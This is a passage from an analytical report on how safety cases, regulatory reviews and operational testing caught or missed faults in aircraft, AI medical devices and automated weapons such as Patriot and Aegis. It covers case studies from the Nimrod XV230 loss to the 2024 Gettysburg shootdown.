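On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a bay that had no fire suppression system and was inaccessible to the crew. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes and published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

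According to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer introduced the design flaws when it fitted the first hot duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979 and installed permanent air-to-air refueling equipment in about 1989. The safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, was the best opportunity to notice that these changes had put fuel close to a source of ignition. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

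BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct (H73) was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company's reports contained only a vague recommendation for more work. At the handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that the work was finished, and they deliberately did not disclose how many hazards they had left open.

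The project team signed anyway, having given the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision and without having read the reports carefully. The wing commander who signed off the safety case had failed to check it carefully, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. QinetiQ had sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives signed without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

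As with the four groups at Minot, the extra signatures added very little protection because each organization relied on another to have read the documents. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The work being signed off had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

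Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Under the calculation by Littlewood and Strigini described earlier, an observer with no prior opinion who had seen 30 years without such a fire would still put the chance of a fire in the next five years at about one in seven. The aircraft had also changed during that time. Its permanent refueling equipment had been in service for only about 15 years by 2004, and using 15 years in the calculation raises the chance to one in four. The RAF was also flying its aging Nimrods harder, over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

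The people who flew and repaired the Nimrod might have noticed more, but nobody at RAF Kinloss, its home base, had helped write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. A duct on another Nimrod burst in November 2004, which The Nimrod Review calls a missed "wake up call". The ministry was going through years of cuts and reorganization at the time, and the review holds senior leaders responsible for the resulting distraction.

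The review concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Hindsight probably influenced this conclusion, since investigators who already knew where the fire had started could hardly avoid noticing H73. But counting the hazards marked "Open" required neither hindsight nor knowledge of aircraft. A document review should catch this kind of gap most easily, but the reviewers missed it because they didn't read the documents. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for the company's failings and apologized. According to Army Technology, the officer who had led the project team told the inquest that his team had made mistakes in assessing the hazard.

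Haddon-Cave found similar problems across military safety cases, which consultants often wrote at great length and auditors checked for procedure rather than substance. Lord Cullen had heard much the same about British railways after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them shorter and written in-house, with a major role for operators. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. British military aviation kept the old name. *MASSC*, a manual from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, still puts responsibility on the operator, who is supposed to understand the system best.

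### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two 737 MAX planes later crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, conventional flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

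Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle properly in extreme maneuvers at high speed. In the early design, two different kinds of sensor had to detect such a maneuver before MCAS acted, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, flight tests showed a handling problem at low speed as well. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it act on only one kind of sensor, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. A single faulty sensor could now activate MCAS, and MCAS could move the tail again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected the first movement.

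The safety assessment that Boeing had given the FAA still listed the old limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers had considered the change and judged that it made the hazard no worse, so they did not revise the assessment. The FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers did not. Boeing later maintained that the FAA had considered the final version. That may be true of the agency as a whole, but an engineer relying on the assessment would still have seen the old limit.

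Updating the number might not have been enough, because the assessment also relied on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognize an unwanted MCAS movement and respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Later simulations included the nose-down movement but left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would trigger at the same time. The House committee's final report lists faulty assumptions about pilots unfamiliar with MCAS among the causes, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

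That assumption affected the aircraft's design as well as the paperwork. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor.

Delegation made people outside Boeing less likely to question the rating. The FAA authorizes manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf, and Boeing paid the people who did this for the 737 MAX. One of them asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design kept that weakness. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied reported undue pressure. The committee listed "conflicted representation" among its five main factors. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final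 Committee Report* (2020) quotes the report's criticism of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

There is still a good argument for delegation. The FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, the manufacturer's engineers know the design best, and flying became extremely safe during the decades when the agency relied on them. Congress kept the system but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now check the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical design feature before delegating approval of that feature.

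The growth of MCAS is a warning for military AI, because a system can become more dangerous without any change to its model. Suppose the Army lets the loitering munition search a square 30 kilometers on a side instead of 10, and extends the time limit to match. The area is nine times larger, so the munition might pass 45 harmless vehicles instead of five. If it attacks 1 percent of those it passes, the chance that it attacks at least one rises from 5 percent to 36 percent, assuming it can keep attacking or the Army launches replacements. The developers changed only two numbers in a settings file. A reviewer would need a current list of what the munition may do, with the date of each change, to see that the old safety case no longer applies.

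### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide a larger sample than accident inquiries, and some of them use machine learning. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The process does not require a prospective trial on patients, so the FDA can base its decision mostly on documents and tests on existing data.

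*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI medical devices with the FDA's recall records. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
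| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |
| Groups compared | No reported clinical validation, against some | No information on clinical studies, against published studies |
| Difference | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

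Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events across 60 devices, many of which had more than one. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, the closest medical equivalent to a targeting model that misidentifies a truck. The share of recall events in the first year was about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. They estimate that about 8 percent of cleared AI devices face a recall within five years. That roughly indicates how many faulty devices get through, but calculating the FDA's detection rate would also require knowing how many faulty devices it turned away.

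An odds ratio of 2.8 is large. If 3 percent of validated devices were recalled, about 8 percent of the others would be. The 2026 result is much weaker, and its interval includes the possibility of no difference, although Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information was associated with a higher chance of recall. The two results are compatible, because Ren and colleagues compared different groups and used a statistical model that pulls weak effects toward zero, so they may have understated a real difference. The two studies must cover many of the same devices, so the second is a poor independent test of the first.

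Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that validation prevents recalls. Companies that pay for clinical studies may also write better software. Devices without studies may be riskier types, though Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. Suppose two groups of 100 devices each contain ten faulty ones. If users report 60 percent of the faults in the first group and 30 percent in the second, the first will have six recalls and the second three, even though the groups are of equal quality.

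This could partly explain why publicly traded companies, which made 53.2 percent of the devices in the 2025 study, accounted for 91.8 percent of the recalls. Their devices had 5.9 times the odds of recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press companies to launch early, but products from big companies probably also have more users, who would find more faults.

Missing validation could still be a useful warning even if it isn't the cause, since an official who sees no clinical study in the package has some reason to ask for more evidence. Reports from users may be a better warning. In the 2026 study, devices flagged by an automated search of safety reports were recalled at about four times the rate of others, though the interval around that estimate ran from barely above 1 to 13. Some of this association is circular, since the same fault can produce both the report and the recall.

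The federal health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures in the 2025 study. The article also cites a review that found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before approval "frequently" do worse in varied real settings. Good results in a military AI system's documentation package would therefore be only partly reassuring, even if the contractor had tested on real images.

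### Do safety cases invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases, which she examined in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She mainly objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and discount the rest, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She also objects that engineers often write the argument after the design is finished, when it can do little except justify decisions already made.

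A contractor can mislead reviewers without inventing anything, by citing only its best test results. Suppose a munition succeeds on 90 percent of launches, and the contractor runs five sets of 20 launches. Each set has a 12 percent chance of containing no failures, so there is a 48 percent chance that at least one of the five will be perfect. A safety case could then cite 20 successes in 20 launches, while the full record would show about ten failures in 100. The contractor may sincerely believe that bad weather or an old version of the software affected the other four sets.

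Leveson, who prefers regulators to prescribe what developers must do, argued on an engineers' mailing list in 2014 that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because developers don't choose which information to give the regulator. Peter Ladkin (2014), a professor in Bielefeld, replied by asking why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf didn't then suffer from the same bias "in spades". The 737 MAX case suggests that some of them may have. Boeing followed a prescribed process rather than writing a safety case in the British sense, but its engineers still had to choose what reaction time to assume for the pilots and which alarms to simulate. A required process can reduce selective reporting, for example by making the contractor submit all five sets of launches, but somebody still has to judge what the results mean.

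Leveson also wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson disputes this in *“The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”: A review*. The comparison is weak because offshore drilling is dangerous, and Britain introduced offshore safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Defenders of safety cases partly accept the criticism that they are prone to confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) says that a good safety case must also examine why the system might be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers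 have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of such bias. Haddon-Cave had more reason than most to reject safety cases, but he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Both sides could agree to have someone argue that a system is unsafe. One participant in the *NYTimes* mailing-list thread where Leveson and Ladkin disagreed wrote that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Nobody had the job of arguing against safety at Nimrod's handover meetings. An army could give a small team the whole test record and two weeks to write the case that the munition is unsafe. The team would also be biased, but toward finding danger, so it would have a reason to look for water tankers.

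### Is there evidence that safety cases work?

NASA funded some of the most thorough studies of whether assurance cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in different fields and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. In their second report, from 2017, they examined what it would mean for such cases to "work" and collected seven claims, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer, and offer a more efficient route to certification. Habli and colleagues observe that the support for these claims came entirely from interviews and published literature, very little of it systematic. Interviews can't settle whether safety cases work, because people who have spent years writing them are likely to think well of them.

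*Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (Graydon, 2020) restates claims about the benefits of safety cases as testable hypotheses. Each compares a form of argument with an alternative and specifies who benefits and how. For example, a diagram might help reviewers find more false assumptions than plain text does. Habli and colleagues welcome the hypotheses but find them disconnected, and they object that the type of system matters as much as the form of argument. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for an airliner's braking software but could reduce accidents for a drone that taxis itself. If they are right, military AI has more to gain from safety cases than most systems do, because both the technology and its use are new.

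Habli and colleagues write that "empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak". Their verdict carries some weight because they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method. They add that hardly anyone has measured whether other safety methods work either, and that weak evidence doesn't mean a method has no value. They see the practical question as whether safety cases do more good than other uses of the same money.

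Whether a safety case is the better use of money may depend on the price of a test launch. Suppose a safety case costs $300,000 and the munition has already had 20 successful launches, which show at 95 percent confidence that it works at least 86 percent of the time. If a launch costs $30,000, the same money would buy ten more, which would raise that figure only to 90 percent even if all succeeded. If a launch costs $3,000, it would buy 100 more and could raise the figure to 97 percent. People who want faster fielding therefore have a good argument for spending the money on launches when the munition is cheap. But another hundred launches over the army's own trucks would not show how the munition responds to water tankers, and a good safety case might prompt somebody to ask about them.

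An inexpensive experiment could test whether safety cases help reviewers find false assumptions. Researchers could put a few false assumptions in the documents for an imaginary weapon, then give half the reviewers a safety case and the other half the same evidence as an ordinary package. If reviewers with the safety case found a given false assumption 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, about 100 people in each group would be enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Military test schools and staff colleges could supply that many reviewers in a year or two. The researchers should also record how many reviewers opened every document.

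## What did reviews miss in military systems that later failed?

Most well-documented failures of automated weapons involve radars, missiles and guns that use hand-written rules, not machine learning. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, lists several such weapons that the United States has fielded for decades, including the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air defense system. Each can select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions. These weapons are relevant to military AI because officials had to answer much the same questions before fielding them: whether the software would classify objects correctly in a crowded sky, and whether a tired crew would notice if it didn't. Reviewing them was easier in one respect than reviewing a neural network, because an engineer could read the rules.

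A fault is "known" here if someone reported it before the failure, "knowable" if an affordable test or a careful reading would have exposed it, and "new" otherwise. It would be unfair to blame a review for missing a new fault.

### Accidents at sea

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy had bought the ship's Aegis system mainly to defend fleets in the open ocean against massed Soviet attacks. That day the Vincennes was using it in a narrow strait, under a civilian air route, while fighting Iranian gunboats.

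The crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported an F-14 fighter descending toward the ship, and one operator reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The large screens didn't show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator in the middle of a gun battle had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted what the crew took in.

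This was a mismatch between the system and its operators, and it could have been found beforehand. The Navy's tests had focused on whether Aegis could track and destroy attackers. A simulator session with a gunboat fight and an airliner would have cost very little compared with a cruiser. It might still have missed the problem, because not every crew would make the mistake. The captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. If one crew in five would make such a mistake, a trial with three crews would miss it about half the time.

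Two accidents with the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for close defense, had simpler causes. In 1989, the gun on the USS El Paso destroyed a target drone, fired again at the falling wreckage and hit the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer. In 1996, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing its practice target, though both crew members survived. The guns tracked real objects accurately, but friendly forces were within range when they fired. A reminder checklist might well have prevented both accidents.

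### The clock at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Auditors at the General Accounting Office, which worked for Congress, traced the failure to a small error in arithmetic. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One-tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer kept only 24 bits of it, so each count came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts:

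3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Patriot's radar confirms a target by scanning where the computer predicts the target will be next. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in a third of a second, so the radar scanned the wrong place and the computer dropped the track.

The Army had designed Patriot to move often and to run for a few hours at a time, so ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal the drift. But two weeks before the attack, Israeli users told the Army that their batteries lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. Army officials assumed that American crews didn't run theirs that long. On February 21 they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer took only a minute or two and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

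An earlier update had contributed to the failure. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, explained in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion at some points in the code but not at others. Before the update, the errors had largely canceled out. A reviewer who looked only at the new conversion would have found it better than the old one.

Patriot might not have saved the soldiers even with a correct clock, because it may have intercepted few Scuds. The Army first claimed that it had intercepted 45 of 47, then lowered its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the General Accounting Office put the figure at 9 percent and the Israeli military put it at 2 percent.

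### Two aircraft in eleven days

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected. The board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

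Late on March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the screen, it appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried it by IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system in which an aircraft answers a coded signal, and fired after getting no reply.

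The British board of inquiry found a long chain of causes, which appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004):

- **Classification.** Programmers had based the criteria for an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had.
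- **The aircraft's IFF.** Ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before takeoff and it worked. There is no firm evidence that it answered anyone during the mission. The likeliest explanation is a power failure of a kind that the cockpit might not display.
- **The battery's IFF.** All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded its codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure in the Tornado could have silenced both modes.
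- **Communications.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.
- **Training.** The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practiced recognizing generic threats, but not false alarms. Had they waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

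The board also faulted the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the instructions for flying without IFF. American investigators blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both inquiries found that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, so a crew could shoot down a friendly aircraft without breaking the approved rules.

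Commanders then tried to make another such accident less likely. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

On April 2, electromagnetic interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on a Patriot screen. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were set to fire at ballistic missiles automatically. When the first launcher came to ready, the computer fired an interceptor. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the predicted meeting point, found no missile there, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The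 jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to his carrier and died instantly, as The Register (2004) reported.

The standby routine was sensible, but it made the order to go to "ready" the last step before firing, and the person giving the order didn't realize this. Directive 3000.09 now treats a change in the rules for moving between operating states as a reason to consider retesting the whole system. It is unclear whether anyone tried the standby routine in a simulator before using it in the war. An hour of simulation with a few tactical directors might have shown that some of them misunderstood it.

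### What the Army already knew

The encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" for a lasting fix. The people who received the exercise results therefore either didn't act or didn't do enough.

The dangers of automatic mode were also known. According to Hawley, engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to confuse with targets. Studies Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested the mode was unsuitable against ordinary air threats, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use it. But ballistic missiles come in too fast for manual control, so crews switched on automatic mode in the 1991 war. Hawley thinks the apparent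 success against Scuds then made the Army complacent. The Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

Hawley set out the risks in a 1992 paper and raised them with the people developing Patriot and its training, but "got nowhere". Operational tests after 1991 also produced some of the same kinds of incidents. It is unclear how many there were, who read the reports on them, or what those readers decided. The board's full report is classified, and Hawley does not give a count.

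Hawley has an interest in having been right, and the 1992 paper was not published until 2005. But a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley claims only that human factors specialists can predict what kinds of error an automated system will lead to, not when or how often. An official who receives such a warning has to weigh a vague danger against a definite benefit, as NASA's managers did the night before Challenger's launch.

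Automation helps against saturation attacks, which can overwhelm crews who control each shot by hand. Despite his criticism, Hawley still supports a high level of automation against them. The Army's mistake was to use settings meant for such an attack in a war where nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.

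When real missiles are so rare compared with sorties, even a very accurate classifier is untrustworthy. Suppose the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. With 1,000 real missiles and the same number of sorties, only 0.4 percent of its alarms would be wrong. A crew trained to trust the software could reasonably do so in the second war, but the same trust would be dangerous in the first, even though the software was equally accurate.

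Patriot's error rate in 2003 depends on whether it is calculated per sortie or per engagement. The system shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. A documentation package could truthfully include either figure. Testing could not have measured the rate per sortie in advance, since ruling out a rate of one shootdown in 20,000 with 95 percent confidence takes about 60,000 sorties without an error, more than the coalition flew in the war. Testers could still have tested the components separately. IFF failures were common enough to show up in ordinary exercises, and running recorded flight paths of friendly aircraft through the classification software would have required few resources.

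### What changed afterward

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Each shot then needed specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight". Nobody died as a result because no more missiles came, but a few more Iraqi launches could have made the restriction deadlier than the fault. Supporters of faster fielding can fairly cite this as a case of commanders discovering a weakness mid-war and having only crude ways to deal with it, but it is an equally good argument for finding the weakness earlier.

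The Army also added a check on engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and it kept moving people out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when events departed from the test script. He partly blames the Pentagon's acquisition process, which leaves most serious evaluation until just before a milestone decision, when a program has neither the time nor the money to redesign anything.

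Directive 3000.09 would probably exempt a new Patriot system from the senior review because it is an operator-supervised weapon that defends bases. The exemption therefore covers a type of weapon with one of the best-documented records of killing friendly troops.

### The Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had attacked the strike group that night.

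TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that the ship had recently undergone a deep modernization, including its air defenses, and was the first cruiser of its class to complete the program. A statement in Liberty Nation's *US Navy Shooting Down Own Fighter Points to Larger Problem* says the ship made a successful test intercept in 2024 using the updated software. One success in one attempt shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that a system works at least 5 percent of the time, and hitting a target is no evidence that a crew can recognize a friendly aircraft.

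People aboard already knew about much of what went wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators found the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly and in several ways. They also found that Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. But the crew members on watch didn't know that the IFF was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar.

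The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defense it directed. Any readiness report would have counted the group's two-day joint exercise as complete, but in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a strike group official complains that it left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else. "We just had to be like, that's done, that's done," the official told investigators.

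The captain decided to fire, not the software. Investigators called the decision "neither responsible nor prudent" but also thought that people at several levels could have prevented it. A captain who waits too long over a real anti-ship missile may also lose the ship. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. Combined risks like these grow faster than people expect. If a ship has three independent ways of recognizing a friendly aircraft, and each is unavailable 2 percent of the time, all three are unavailable together about 8 times in a million. If each is unavailable 30 percent of the time, all three are unavailable 27 times in 1,000, which is more than 3,000 times as often. An officer who signed off on each defect separately could find every one tolerable and miss the combined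 risk.

The Navy did not find out until after the shootdown that the IFF software problem affected other types of ship as well as cruisers. It has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The fault was already known aboard one ship, and the Navy could have discovered it across the fleet, since more than 30 warships had taken part in the same fighting. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. It omits the software problem, so an official who relied on it could conclude that the equipment was sound.

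Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* claims that one operator identified the jet correctly, but that a computer fault known since 2021 delayed the report. This is unconfirmed, but would make matters worse if true.

### Claims about machine learning

Failures of fielded weapons that use machine learning are much harder to establish. The best-documented case so far is probably a Russian drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes it as the first such case Ukraine has documented. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that forensic teams found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian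 Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says the drone was heading for propane tanks when it hit a wall.

The deaths and the computer seem well established, and the missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but the software's objective is inferred. The three accounts also retell a single New York Times report, so they don't independently confirm it. Even if they are entirely accurate, the case reveals little about review. The drone may have recognized the tanks correctly and then flown badly, which would be a guidance failure rather than a classification failure. Experts described the system as experimental, and it is unclear whether Russian officials reviewed it at all.

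Another incident shows how quickly people attribute an accident to AI. On March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that the cause was under investigation. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) named a Patriot battery as the likely culprit and drew lessons about AI, though it acknowledged that the cause might never become known. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the matter suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. If they were right, a pilot probably made the mistake, and the incident has nothing to do with automated weapons.

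An American aircraft also shot down a US F-16 on December 4, 2026. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the investigation is still open, and nothing so far points to an automated weapon. Press reports have linked AI to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but the Pentagon had published no findings by late November.

### Which review might have helped?

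Reviewers had a reasonable chance of catching most of the faults in the older cases, though often not by reading documents.

| Case | Kind of failure | Known, knowable or new | Review that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Mismatch with operators; use in a crowded strait | Knowable | Operational testing with airliners and crews under stress |
| Phalanx accidents, 1989 and 1996 | Mismatch with operators | Knowable | A checklist covering what else the gun could hit |
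| Dhahran, 1991 | Fault in the software, exposed by longer running times | Known for two weeks | A test lasting several days, or a comparison of planned and actual running times |
| Tornado, 2003 | Overly broad criteria, faulty IFF, a crew trained to trust the system | IFF weakness known; the rest mostly knowable | A check of the settings against Iraq's weapons, and of codes and radio links before duty |
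| F/A-18, 2003 | Mismatch with operators, triggered by interference | Risk of automatic mode known; danger of the standby routine knowable | A simulator trial of the standby routine |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Faulty equipment and an unprepared team | Known aboard; knowable across the fleet | A readiness review that added up the defects, and a longer joint exercise |

ARI wants systems certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, because it considers brittleness and opacity design problems and thinks the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The cases only partly support this. An early review could have questioned Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode or the Aegis screens that left out altitude. But no review before the contract could have found that a battery's radios were still in transit or that a cruiser's IFF would fail for weeks. Those faults arose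 in the field, so someone there had to be responsible for reviewing the whole system again.

Readers can't calculate a detection rate from the table, because it leaves out the faulty weapons that reviewers stopped. The sample is also skewed, because armed forces investigate most thoroughly when they kill their own or allied personnel, or when an incident draws worldwide attention. They also publish only part of what they find. For example, the Navy redacted many of the conclusions from its Gettysburg investigation.

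Hindsight bias can also make it misleading to call a problem "known". Suppose a program has a list of 200 open problems when officials approve it, and one of them later causes a shootdown. Investigators will find that problem on the list and ask why nobody fixed it, but the officials did not know which of the 200 it would be. To judge them fairly, we would need to know how many equally worrying problems caused no harm. The incidents that Hawley mentions in tests of Patriot upgrades might help to answer this. If the Army counted them and recorded which ones it fixed before fielding and which later recurred in service, the result would be much closer to a detection rate than any list of accidents can get.

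## What does independent operational testing find that paperwork misses?

The Pentagon's operational test office has published figures on how often American weapons that passed design reviews and earlier tests do badly once ordinary troops use them. Most of these weapons are conventional systems such as ships, vehicles and radios, so the figures are only indirect evidence about machine learning.

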